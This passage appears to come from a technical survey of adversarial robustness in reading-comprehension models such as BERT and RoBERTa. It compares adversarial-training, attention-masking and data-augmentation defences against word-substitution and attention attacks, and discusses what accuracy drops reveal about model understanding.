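1. It starts each question with a small perturbation.
2. It computes how the loss would change if the perturbation changed, and moves the perturbation one step in the direction that raises the loss.
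3. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, it scales it back to a norm of 0.1.
4. After one or two such steps, it updates the model's weights.

The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its length. If the right option's lead were a linear function of the input, $w \cdot x$, the worst perturbation of length $\epsilon$ would point against $w$ and cut the lead by $\epsilon\|w\|$. A random perturbation of the same length would typically change it by only $\epsilon\|w\|/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. A 128-token input to BERT-base has 128 × 768, or about 98,000, coordinates, so the worst perturbation would change the lead roughly 300 times as much as a random one. BERT is not linear, but random noise is still the natural control for adversarial training.

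FreeLB and SMART, both from 2020, are well-known variants of adversarial training. FreeLB updates the weights using every intermediate perturbation, not just the last one, so the computation in the inner steps also contributes to training. SMART penalizes changes in the model's output between the original input and a nearby one, so small changes to the input affect the output less.

CreAT, the method of Wu and colleagues, changes what the inner search tries to achieve. Let $h(x)$ be the vectors that the encoder outputs, before the final layer turns them into scores, and let $S$ be their cosine similarity. CreAT looks for the perturbation that maximizes

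$$L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta) \;-\; \tau\, S\big[h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big].$$

The search now favors perturbations that raise the loss and move the encoder's output away from its original value. The constant $\tau$ weights the change in output against the loss, and $\tau = 0$ gives ordinary adversarial training.

### Effects on clean accuracy

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with each method and report averages over five runs. The table gives clean accuracy in percent and includes MNLI, a sentence-inference task, for comparison.

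| Training method | MNLI | RACE | DREAM | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 85.5 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 39.8 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.2 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 36.0 |
| CreAT | 85.3 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 40.5 |

All four methods gain about a point on MNLI, but their results differ on the multiple-choice datasets. Ordinary adversarial training lowers scores by 3.4 points on HellaSwag and 2.3 on RACE. Its 0.8-point gain on DREAM is about the size of the variation between runs. CreAT gains 3.0 points on DREAM, well outside that variation, and 1.1 on HellaSwag.

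The step size in the inner search may partly explain the loss on HellaSwag. FreeLB scored 39.8% with a step of 0.001 but only 36.6% with a step of 0.1, close to the 36.0% of ordinary adversarial training. Wu and colleagues list a step of 0.1 for every dataset, although they also say that they tuned it. If each step has a fixed length, two steps of 0.001 use only 2% of the budget, so FreeLB's better score came from an attack that hardly perturbed the input. A stronger attack during training therefore seems to have lowered the score on HellaSwag.

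All of these figures are clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not attack their models on DREAM or HellaSwag, so the gains show better generalization to unaltered questions but do not measure robust accuracy. Papers in this literature sometimes list HellaSwag under robustness, but only because an adversarial filter chose its distractors.

Robustness gains measured on other tests were modest. On the development set of AdvGLUE, whose altered texts had already fooled several models, plain BERT-base averaged 35.4%, a version fine-tuned with FreeLB averaged 37.6%, and one given extra pretraining with CreAT averaged 39.1%.

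Extra pretraining with CreAT, an adversarial training method, also raised a DeBERTa model's HellaSwag score from 93.0% to 94.9% in 2022. Some of that gain may come from the longer pretraining. When Wu and colleagues gave BERT-base 100,000 more steps of ordinary pretraining, its HellaSwag score rose from 39.4% to 42.6%, while the same number of steps with CreAT raised it to 43.8%. Ordinary pretraining therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement seen with CreAT. They report no such control for DeBERTa.

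### Why the gains differ between tasks

Wu and colleagues propose that ordinary adversarial perturbations cause errors in the final scoring layer but leave the encoder's output almost unchanged, so training on them corrects the scoring layer while the encoder learns little.

The scoring layer's only input is the encoder's output, but a small change in that output can change the score a lot if it is in a direction the layer weights heavily. Suppose the encoder's output for an option is $(10,\ 0.1)$ and the scoring layer multiplies it by $(0,\ 10)$, which gives a score of 1. If a perturbation moves the output to $(10,\ -0.1)$, the score falls to −1, even though the two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

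To test the idea, they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, MNLI, DREAM and HellaSwag and recorded the training loss on the perturbed input. They also recorded the lowest cosine similarity in each text between a token's output vectors before and after the perturbation. They averaged both measurements over the first 20% of training, before the model had adapted.

Ordinary adversarial training produced the highest loss on all four tasks. On SST-2 and MNLI, where it raised accuracy by 1.2 and 0.9 points, it also changed the encoder's output a lot. On HellaSwag it changed the output no more than random noise did, and on DREAM only slightly more. CreAT changed the output most on every task.

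With only four tasks, many other differences between them could produce this correlation. A second experiment, over three runs, tests the explanation more directly by switching parts of the attack on and off.

| Perturbation during training | MNLI | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 63.0 |
| Random | 84.1 | 63.6 |
| Raises the loss (ordinary) | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Moves the encoder's output only | 83.5 | 65.0 |
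| Both (CreAT) | 85.3 | 66.4 |

On DREAM, training with the ordinary attack beats training with random noise by only 0.4 points. Perturbing the encoder's output does better, and combining it with the ordinary attack does best. These results fit the claim that gains from adversarial training depend on disturbing the encoder. On MNLI, however, perturbing the output alone leaves the model slightly worse than no perturbation. Disturbing the encoder seems to help on dialogue questions, but the evidence doesn't show that the gains *necessarily* depend on it.

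### Masking attention during training

A defence can also perturb attention, which HackAttend targets. Wu, Ding and colleagues trained a small network to mask attention cells while the main model learned to keep its prediction steady, so the network also serves as a defence.

This training method raised BERT-base's clean accuracy from 62.9% to 64.3% on DREAM and from 39.7% to 40.8% on HellaSwag. DeBERTa-large's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 94.3% to 95.4%, but the runs varied by more than a point either way, so that gain is uncertain. On 512-token inputs, training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning and slightly less time than the fastest version of FreeLB.

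Random masks did much worse. When Wu, Ding and colleagues masked each cell with a probability of 10%, BERT-base's accuracy on HellaSwag fell to 36.5%. Random masks in the proportions the small network had learned gave only 38.3%.

S-Attend, Liong and colleagues' defence, also masks attention at random during training, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 50% in every head. It adds little computation because it needs no inner search. They report that it lowers clean accuracy only slightly on DREAM and raises accuracy on ReClor by a point when the probability is 50%. By contrast, 10% masks caused a 3-point loss on HellaSwag. The discrepancy could come from the dataset, since Liong and colleagues did not test S-Attend on HellaSwag, or from differences in how the two programs apply the masks.

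S-Attend's gain on ReClor is small, since one point is five of the 500 validation questions. The gain also appears at only one of the three masking probabilities tested. At the other two, 10% and 20%, S-Attend scored 48.6% and 51.0%, below the undefended model's 51.8%.

### Defended models under word substitution

Liong and colleagues tested S-Attend, FreeLB, CreAT and data augmentation against two attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. For data augmentation, they added questions altered by one of the two attacks to the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT-base, with the best S-Attend setting for each dataset.

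| Defence | ReClor clean | ReClor, TextFooler | ReClor, BERT-Attack | DREAM clean | DREAM, TextFooler | DREAM, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 64.7 | 19.3 | 3.8 |
| FreeLB | 50.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| CreAT | 49.0 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 65.0 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| TextFooler questions added | 47.8 | 47.4 | 47.8 | 57.4 | 55.6 | 54.1 |
| BERT-Attack questions added | 47.4 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
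| S-Attend | 52.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 |

At face value, every defence works almost perfectly on ReClor. Under TextFooler, the FreeLB model loses only one of its 252 correct answers. On DREAM, the defended models are still 52% to 56% accurate under either attack. Data augmentation lowers clean accuracy on DREAM by 7 to 9 points, but FreeLB, CreAT and S-Attend avoid this drop.

Defences this different would not normally all cut a search's success rate from over 95% to almost zero. An obvious alternative explanation is that the attack programs never searched for errors in the defended models.

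### Adaptive and transferred attacks

An adaptive attack runs a new search for altered questions that fool the defended model. A transferred attack reuses questions altered to fool the undefended model, and the defended model's accuracy on this fixed set can be far higher than its robust accuracy. Suppose each question has 50 permitted versions, and each model gets three of them wrong, with no overlap between the two models' errors. Both models have a robust accuracy of zero, because a thorough search would find a version of every question that each model gets wrong. Yet the defended model scores 100% on the questions altered to fool the undefended one.

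Liong and colleagues do not say clearly whether they built a new test set for each model or one set per attack. They describe the robust figures as results on "adversarial augmented test sets using respective attackers", which could mean either, but several details point to one set per attack.

- With TextFooler questions added to its training, BERT-base scores 47.8% on ReClor both before and after BERT-Attack. In an adaptive test, this would mean that the attack failed on all 239 of the model's right answers, though it had succeeded on 249 of the undefended model's 259. On a transferred set, a few broken answers and a few accidental repairs would cancel out.
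- BERT-Attack was much stronger than TextFooler against the undefended model on DREAM, by 15 points. Against the defended models, the two attacks differ by at most 1.5 points, and neither is consistently stronger.
- In their worked example, the researchers give the same altered film review, with "solid" changed to "hard", to both the ordinary model and the S-Attend model.
- The defended models' losses of 0 to 11 points are like those on RACE and MMLU, where questions altered against one model cost other, undefended models 4 to 9 points.

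None of this is proof, and a search that stopped too early could also produce small drops. But transfer is the more likely reading.

If the sets were transferred, the table lacks an essential control, a second undefended BERT-base fine-tuned with a different random seed. That model might also score around 50% on ReClor, since small differences between training runs can be enough to make an attack tuned to one model fail on another. In that case, the recovery from 0.8% could not be credited to the defence. A high score would still be useful evidence about an attacker who can query only an old version of the model, but it would not show how the new version performs when the attacker can query it.

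The remedy is a new search over the 240 to 260 questions each defended model answers correctly. TextFooler took about two seconds per successful attack on ReClor, so this should take minutes, or perhaps hours if most attacks fail.

### Attention masks against the defended models

Liong and colleagues also ran HackAttend against the defended models. Here the attack almost certainly ran a new search on each model, because they mention that S-Attend sometimes increases the number of tries, which only a new search could reveal. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

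| Defence | ReClor, 1% mask | ReClor, 0.1% mask | DREAM, 1% mask | DREAM, 0.1% mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 91.2 |
| FreeLB | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 88.3 |
| CreAT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| S-Attend | 100.0 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 85.1 |

No defence makes a practical difference with the 1% mask. S-Attend helps a little with the 0.1% mask, but robust accuracy is still only about 7% on ReClor and 10% on DREAM, if these are the same S-Attend models as before. Liong and colleagues acknowledge that attention remains vulnerable after smoothing.

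The type of attack may explain only part of the striking contrast with word substitution. FreeLB and CreAT train on perturbed embeddings, which Wu, Ding and colleagues found hardly change a model's attention. Such training would then give little protection against attacks on attention. But CreAT's perturbations disturb attention more than ordinary ones do, and it still lost every right answer on ReClor. Another likely reason is that HackAttend, unlike the word attacks, was adaptive.

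Training with random attention masks also gives little protection against masks chosen by a search. S-Attend trains with up to half the attention cells masked, yet a search that masks a thousandth of the cells in a matrix still makes most answers wrong. The adversarial masks of Wu, Ding and colleagues are closer to HackAttend's, but Liong and colleagues did not include that method in the comparison.

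### Extra questions written by a language model

Training on more varied questions might make a model less dependent on particular wordings, even without attacks in the training data. Two methods based on this idea have been tested on HellaSwag with adaptive attacks.

G-DAUG, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses the language model GPT-2 to write new questions. One copy learns to write contexts, another right answers and a third distractors. For HellaSwag, a RoBERTa model trained on the original questions then relabels the results. Because many of the generated questions are poor, a filter estimates how much each one, $z$, would change the loss on held-out questions:

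$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the new question, $N$ is the number of training questions, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula avoids retraining the model once per question. Yang and colleagues discard questions with a positive estimate, then choose from the rest to cover as many different words as possible. The model trains on the synthetic questions first and then on the human-written ones, so that the later training can correct errors learned from the synthetic text.

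Yang and colleagues added these questions to the 2,000 HellaSwag questions they had used to train RoBERTa-large. The comparison includes back-translation, which paraphrases the training questions by translating them into another language and back. All figures in the table are percentages, and robust accuracy is again the clean accuracy multiplied by TextFooler's failure rate.

| Extra training data | Clean | 10% of words replaced by synonyms | TextFooler fails | Robust |
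|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 63.2 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| Back-translation | 73.0 | 65.4 | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| G-DAUG, random selection | 75.9 | 64.1 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| G-DAUG, filtered and diverse | 76.8 | 65.2 | 21.3 | 16.4 |

G-DAUG improves all the measures, but robust accuracy rises by only about three points and stays well below the 25% chance level. Successful TextFooler attacks also have to change slightly more of the context, an average of 10.5% of the words instead of 9.8%. Back-translation gives the best score on random synonyms but lowers clean accuracy.

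In *GRADA*, Maharana and Bansal (2022) tried to make the generated questions more factual by drawing linked concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and having GPT-2 turn them into contexts. To make the wrong options convincing, they trained one network to write wrong options that would fool a second network, which was trained to tell them from right ones. They then dropped any question if a model trained on the original data gave its right answer a very low or very high probability.

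GRADA raised accuracy on a test set of 1,000 HellaSwag questions from 73.4% to 76.0%. On a development set of the same size, TextFooler's failure rate rose from 19.4% to 20.5%. Each failure rate is based on fewer than 800 correct answers and has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the 1.1-point increase could easily be due to chance.

Maharana and Bansal had people check 50 generated HellaSwag questions. The checkers accepted 92% of the questions and 88% of the right answers, but judged only 26% of the distractors clearly wrong. Any robustness the model gained therefore came from noisy data, and it is hard to say what in that data helped.

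Neither method approaches the near-complete protection in the ReClor table. They are different defences tested on a different dataset, so the comparison does not settle how FreeLB or S-Attend would perform under a new search. It does show how much these two methods gain when researchers attack each trained model directly.

### Training on the AdvRACE alterations

A model can also score higher after training on altered questions because it has learned to recognize the alterations. Si and colleagues checked for this with RoBERTa-large on RACE. They altered a random quarter of the training questions in one of the four ways used in the AdvRACE benchmark and added the altered versions to the original training set. In another run, they added all four kinds, which doubled the training set. The table gives percent accuracy on each test set.

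| Test questions | No altered training data | + inserted sentences | + swapped letters | + extracted distractors | + generated distractors | + all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Inserted sentences | 62.3 | 88.0 | 57.8 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 88.0 |
| Swapped letters | 69.4 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 75.4 |
| Extracted distractors | 48.8 | 47.0 | 44.9 | 89.4 | 60.3 | 89.9 |
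| Generated distractors | 68.9 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 86.5 | 87.8 |

Training on one kind of alteration helps most with that alteration, and usually little or not at all with the others. Training on all four lowers accuracy on the original questions by 2.7 points but raises the average over the five test sets from 66.6% to 84.4%. However, the model then scores higher on three of the altered sets than on the originals. An alteration meant to mislead should not make a question easier unless it also gives away the answer, so the higher average may not show that the model is more robust.

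Each inserted sentence ends with a wrong option, so a model can learn to reject whichever option appears in the out-of-place sentence. In the earlier dialogue about the missed train, a training sentence might have someone else leaving at 4:15, and the model could rule out 4:15 just because it appears there.

In one test, Si and colleagues inserted a sentence made from the question and the *right* answer, such as one saying the man will leave at 5:15. Ordinary RoBERTa scored 95.8% with this sentence added. After training on inserted sentences, it scored 19.7%, and after training on all four alterations, 11.3%, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

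If the model had learned to ignore the inserted sentences, it should have scored about 82%, its accuracy on the original passages. The table shows 88.0%, so the model evidently reads the inserted sentences and counts them as evidence against the option they name. It learned this new shallow cue from the training data. Mixing in sentences that support the right answer, or mention none of the options, would remove the cue, though Si and colleagues leave better defences to later work.

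Training on extracted distractors raised accuracy on the inserted-sentence test from 62.3% to 76.2%, which Si and colleagues think may reflect less reliance on word matching. This could be a real improvement, since the model never saw an inserted sentence in training. The model could instead have learned to distrust any option whose words appear in the passage. Si and colleagues did not test this model with helpful sentences.

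The option-only experiment was repeated for the two alterations that replace distractors. RoBERTa trained and tested on the options alone scored 39.8% on the original RACE questions, 73.8% with extracted distractors and 83.7% with generated ones. In the altered questions, exam writers wrote the right answers and a program supplied all the wrong ones, so the model can tell them apart by style, without the passage or the question.

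For generated distractors, the option-only score is within three points of the 86.5% that the fully trained model reached when given the complete input. HellaSwag also pairs human-written correct endings with machine-written wrong ones, but its adversarial filter removes many of the differences between them. AdvRACE's distractors went through no comparable filter.

Testing a model on distractors from a source absent from its training gives a better estimate of the real gain. Training on generated distractors raised accuracy on extracted ones from 48.8% to 60.3%, and training on extracted distractors raised accuracy on generated ones from 68.9% to 73.3%. Even these smaller gains may come partly from a cue common to both sets, because in both the right answer is the only option a person wrote.

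## What a drop in accuracy shows about understanding

The inference from a sharp drop in accuracy to shallow cues, and so to a lack of understanding, has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The altered question has the same right answer as the original.
2. A reader who understood the original question would also answer the altered one correctly.
3. Nothing except reliance on shallow cues explains the model's errors.
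4. Therefore the model relies on shallow cues.

In reading comprehension, the argument goes back to *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which added a misleading sentence to the end of passages from SQuAD. A program wrote each sentence by changing the names, numbers and adjectives in the question, picking a fake answer of the right type, and joining the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

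One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gives the answer, John Elway. When a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the passage, a model that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

The table shows F1 scores for 16 models and for people, where each human answer is the majority vote of three crowd workers. The model average for one random sentence is calculated from the 16 published scores.

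| | Original passage | One added sentence, chosen at random | Worst of up to five added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

### Does the right answer stay the same?

When a sentence that Jia and Liang added to a passage fools a model, the model has almost always made a real mistake. They read 100 such cases and found only one where the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question. With a sample of that size, the true share of cases like that one is probably below about 5%.

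The word substitutions on DREAM, ReClor and HellaSwag have not been checked in this way. HackAttend meets the condition automatically because it does not change the text.

### Would a reader who understood be unaffected?

One random sentence lowered human accuracy by 3.4 points and the models' accuracy by 29, so it made the passages much harder for the models than for people. The comparison is less clear in the last column, where people lost 13 points.

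Jia and Liang attribute most of the drop in human accuracy to ordinary slips. Up to five versions of each question went to different groups of workers, and the question counted as a failure if any group got it wrong. If each group gets 7.4% of questions wrong and groups err independently, at least one of five groups will err on 32% of questions. People scored 20.5 points below perfect, so slips alone could account for their errors. Only 27.3% of people's new errors were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models examined in detail.

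A successful word attack on DREAM or ReClor took 64 to 170 tries on average. A person who understood a dialogue but had a 1% chance of error on each version of it would have a 63% chance of getting at least one of 100 versions wrong. Nobody appears to have tried the same attack on people. Without that comparison, robust accuracy near zero does not show that the model reads worse than a person would under the same attack, though the size of the drop makes it likely.

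### Could something else explain the fall?

Accuracy could instead drop because the altered passages are unlike anything in the training data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, notes that models trained on examples similar to the added sentences are not easily fooled by them.

Jia and Liang trained one model on passages with added sentences, which raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When they put the added sentence at the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject certain names as answers. The recovery therefore doesn't show that the original errors came only from unfamiliar text, or that the retrained model read better.

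Another explanation for a drop is the attacker's search for words that lower the model's score. In one variant, the attacker added ten words without regard to grammar and kept changing them to lower the score. When the candidates included words from the question, the average F1 score of four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When the candidates were only common English words, it still fell to 46.1. Word overlap with the question can't explain much of that drop of about 30 points, because the attacker did not draw on the question's words. Narrow margins, extra distractors and long inputs can also enlarge a drop, as they probably do for BERT-base on the three multiple-choice datasets.

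A drop in accuracy is better evidence that a model relies on a shallow cue when its wrong answers are the ones the cue would lead it to, which total accuracy alone can't show. The 96.6% figure is evidence of this kind. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) also estimates how much each word of the question contributes to the model's answer. In a question about whom Kubiak replaced after Super Bowl XXIV, the word "Super" contributed little, and an added sentence about a replacement after "Champ Bowl XXV" fooled the model. Added sentences tended not to fool the model when they left out a word that contributed a lot.

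How much a drop should change one's mind also depends on how often models that don't rely on shallow cues would suffer it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{drop} \mid \text{relies on cues})}{P(\text{drop} \mid \text{does not})}.$$

If 99% of cue-reliant models and 90% of other models would fail a very strong attack, seeing a model fail raises the odds that it relies on cues by only a tenth. HackAttend at the 1% setting may come close to this, since it turned nearly every right answer on DREAM and ReClor into a wrong one, with or without a defence. A moderate alteration that people handle easily can be more informative than an attack that almost every model fails.

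### Reacting too much and reacting too little

The argument from accuracy drops concerns oversensitivity, where a model changes an answer it should have kept. A model can also be undersensitive and keep an answer it should have changed. The DREAM-style dialogue about the 4:15 train can illustrate both failures.

| Edit to "he has just missed it" | Right answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| "missed" becomes "overlooked" | Still 5:15 | Oversensitive if the model switches to 4:15 |
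| "missed" becomes "caught" | Now 4:15 | Undersensitive if the model stays with 5:15 |

Robust accuracy measures only the failure in the upper row. If an attack program made the edit in the lower row, it would keep 5:15 as the correct answer and count the undersensitive model as robust.

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) searched for the other failure, in which a model keeps its answer when the question changes. They took questions from SQuAD 2.0, where a model can reply that there is no answer, and replaced names with others of the same general type. They looked for a new question to which the model gave its old answer with a higher probability than before.

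In one case, BERT-large was asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack, and it gave the right answer, San Mateo, with a probability of 98%. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, the model still answered San Mateo, with a probability of 99%.

The search succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT-large answered. Welbl and colleagues read 100 of the successful cases and judged that 84% were well-formed questions that needed a different answer or had none, which lowers the rate to about 46%. RoBERTa's uncorrected rate was 34.5%. BERT-large was also initially less confident on the questions where the search succeeded (72.9% against 83.8%), so weak answers seem to play a part here too.

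Oversensitivity and excessive stability can have the same source. Jia and Liang call models "overly stable" because they treat a sentence about Champ Bowl as though it were about the Super Bowl. Welbl and colleagues list the same added sentences among the meaning-preserving changes to which models are oversensitive. Both descriptions fit, since the model's answer changes when it should not, and it changes because the model fails to distinguish two statements with different meanings.

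That would also explain why a defence against undersensitivity helped with the added sentences. When Welbl and colleagues trained BERT-large on questions with swapped names, marked as unanswerable, its F1 score on passages with the worst added sentences rose from 66.0 to 70.3.

### Why defending against one failure can worsen the other

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show how the trade-off arises. Let $O(x)$ be the answer people give to input $x$, and let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives people a different answer:

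$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \neq O(x)\}.$$

Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to an input $x$ that changes its correct answer, leaving out changes that make the input impossible to answer. If training makes a model keep its answer under all changes up to a budget larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the model will ignore some changes that should alter its answer. If the budget is smaller, the model may still react to larger changes that shouldn't.

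In the ReClor-style question about grants, replacing "unless" with "if" changes only one word but reverses the rule. Rewriting the rule as "Only applications that a referee has signed receive a grant" changes most of the words but keeps the meaning. A one-word limit on edits would therefore allow the first edit and exclude the second.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the task. If a distance always put inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers, one could answer any new input by copying the answer of its nearest labelled neighbour. By the same reasoning, a similarity filter that perfectly separated harmless edits to ReClor from answer-changing ones would have to be able to solve ReClor.

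The researchers tested the consequences on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images for which strong defences exist. One defended model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then changed images within that limit so that people saw some of them as a different digit. The guarantee still held, so the model kept the original label on many of these images even though it was now wrong. On 100 images altered by a program, the model agreed with people about 60% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, it agreed 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

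On images that people relabelled after a few pixels had changed, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 80% of the time, while five defended networks agreed 27% to 58% of the time.

There is some evidence of the same effect in language, although dialogues are very different from digits. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found that standard adversarial training may make models more vulnerable to small edits that change the right answer. They tested tasks where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences are paraphrases. They propose training models against both these edits and edits that leave the right answer unchanged.

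Welbl and colleagues used different training labels, so the gains they report are not a clear counterexample. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the original answer even if the edit has made it wrong, whereas they gave the altered questions a new label. After training on questions with swapped names, BERT-large's overall F1 score stayed at 76.5, but it fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on questions with an answer and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on those without one. The model had become more likely to predict that a question had no answer.

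All the defences that researchers tried on DREAM and ReClor, including data augmentation with questions altered by TextFooler, keep the original answer. If one of those alterations turned "unless" into "if", the training data would have taught the model that the two words are interchangeable. Nobody appears to have tested whether the defended models respond to edits that change the right answer.

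### The awkward case of film reviews

HackAttend, an attack that masks attention, broke nearly all of BERT-base's right answers on the three multiple-choice datasets but only about a quarter on the sentiment task SST-2. A model can often classify a film review from a single word, and Liong and colleagues think such keywords explain the difference. If they are right, BERT-base kept most of its right answers on SST-2 because it could use a simple cue, so a larger drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean shallower reading.

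Relying on keywords doesn't protect a model from every attack. In tests by Wang, Bao and colleagues, BERT-Attack turned most of BERT's correct answers on SST-2 into wrong ones. Liong and colleagues discuss a review that calls a film "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis". Changing "solid" to "hard" made the model classify the review as negative, and they take the error as a sign that models depend heavily on matching words. Reliance on keywords thus explains why accuracy survives attacks that leave the keywords intact and falls under attacks that change them.

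On DREAM, a rule that ignores the dialogue can withstand an attack better than a model that uses it. Always picking the longest option scores 34.3%. HackAttend perturbs attention masks, which the rule doesn't use, so the rule would still score 34.3% after the attack, compared with 0.7% for BERT-base, which plainly uses the dialogue to some extent. Word substitutions would also have little effect on the rule, because they rarely change which option is longest.

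A keyword can be more than a shallow cue, since a review that calls a film "inconsistent" is usually negative for that reason. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuned models on contrast sets, in which small edits change the correct label. The best sentiment model scored 95.7% on edited reviews, within a point of its ordinary accuracy. On a contrast set for yes-or-no reading questions, the best model scored 79.3%, about 10 points below its ordinary accuracy. The sentiment models usually responded correctly to edits that changed the label, so their resistance to attention masks isn't necessarily a sign of poor reading.

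### Why an intervention inside the model is different

When the text is edited, people can answer the new question too, so their accuracy shows how a competent reader would handle it. An attention mask leaves the text unchanged but alters the network that reads it. People can't read with 1% of the links between words blocked, so human accuracy can't be used to test the premise about how a reader who understood the text would perform.

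One could object that such an experiment shows nothing about understanding. If someone interfered with a person's brain during reading and the person misread a sentence, we would not conclude that the person had never understood such sentences. Likewise, a model that fails when its attention is blocked may have read the question properly when it was intact.

The objection is a good reason not to use HackAttend's success rate as a score for understanding. The method can still be useful, because an intervention can show which parts of the text an answer depends on. In the train dialogue, suppose that blocking the link between "later" and "hour" changes the answer, but blocking an equally strong link between two irrelevant words does not. That would be evidence that the model computes the departure time from the right words, so the fall in accuracy would count in the model's favour. Ok and Lee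 measured a loss of this kind when they blocked options from attending to the passage.

Random masks also turned most right answers into wrong ones on the three multiple-choice datasets, so HackAttend's results offer little support for any particular account of what the blocked attention cells mean. Many of the errors probably have nothing to do with the links between words that a reader would need to answer the question.

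### Positions in the dispute

A drop in accuracy is the strongest evidence of pattern matching when the alteration targets a specific cue and people barely notice it. Jia and Liang argue on that basis that standard tests are too easy for models that rely on superficial cues. Models have since improved. By 2023, the best fine-tuned model in the study by Gupta and colleagues scored 84.1 on the passages with added sentences, 9.7 points below its ordinary score, compared with an average loss of 39 points in 2017. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, but the 2017 result clearly does not describe later models well.

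It is still unclear what a drop in accuracy shows about a large language model's understanding. The poor robustness that Li and colleagues found on HellaSwag-Pro in 2025 could come from memorized expressions or from ordinary lack of ability. Two results from 2026 bear more directly on the distinction between oversensitivity and undersensitivity. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that some predictions changed between logically equivalent inputs, which is oversensitivity. *Beyond Surface Forms* found failures to follow an edit to the logic, which are at least partly undersensitivity. It is hard to argue that a model with both failures reads carefully, even if neither failure identifies the cue it uses.

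Other researchers blame the tests. Wang, Bao and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to judge models on altered texts that would never occur in reality, and Gupta and colleagues call the success of adversarial attacks exaggerated. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested BERT-based models on five datasets, found that none was robust in every experiment, and identified faults in both the datasets and the evaluation methods. Chizhov and colleagues criticized HellaSwag on similar grounds.

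Models can have real weaknesses even when the tests are faulty. Gupta and colleagues also gave models simple checks of basic skills, such as handling negation or the order of events. Models that scored above 89% at spotting duplicate questions scored as low as 51% on these checks, and larger models improved only up to a point. A model trained on a better set of sentence pairs held up on several tests that earlier models had failed, so some of the fragility probably comes from the training data.

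A third view is that robustness and understanding are separate properties, and the longest-option rule shows that robustness can exist without understanding. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a dataset can contain features that predict the right answer and are hard for an attacker to disturb, even though the answer does not depend on them. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Datasets can also contain features that predict the answer on new examples but that a tiny change can destroy, so a fragile model is not necessarily exploiting an accident of one dataset.

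*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reflects this view by scoring invariance and robust correctness separately. Robustness may also matter for its own sake. Jia and Liang give the example of spam detection, where people do rewrite messages to get past the filter, and a filter that fails is a problem whether or not it understood the message.
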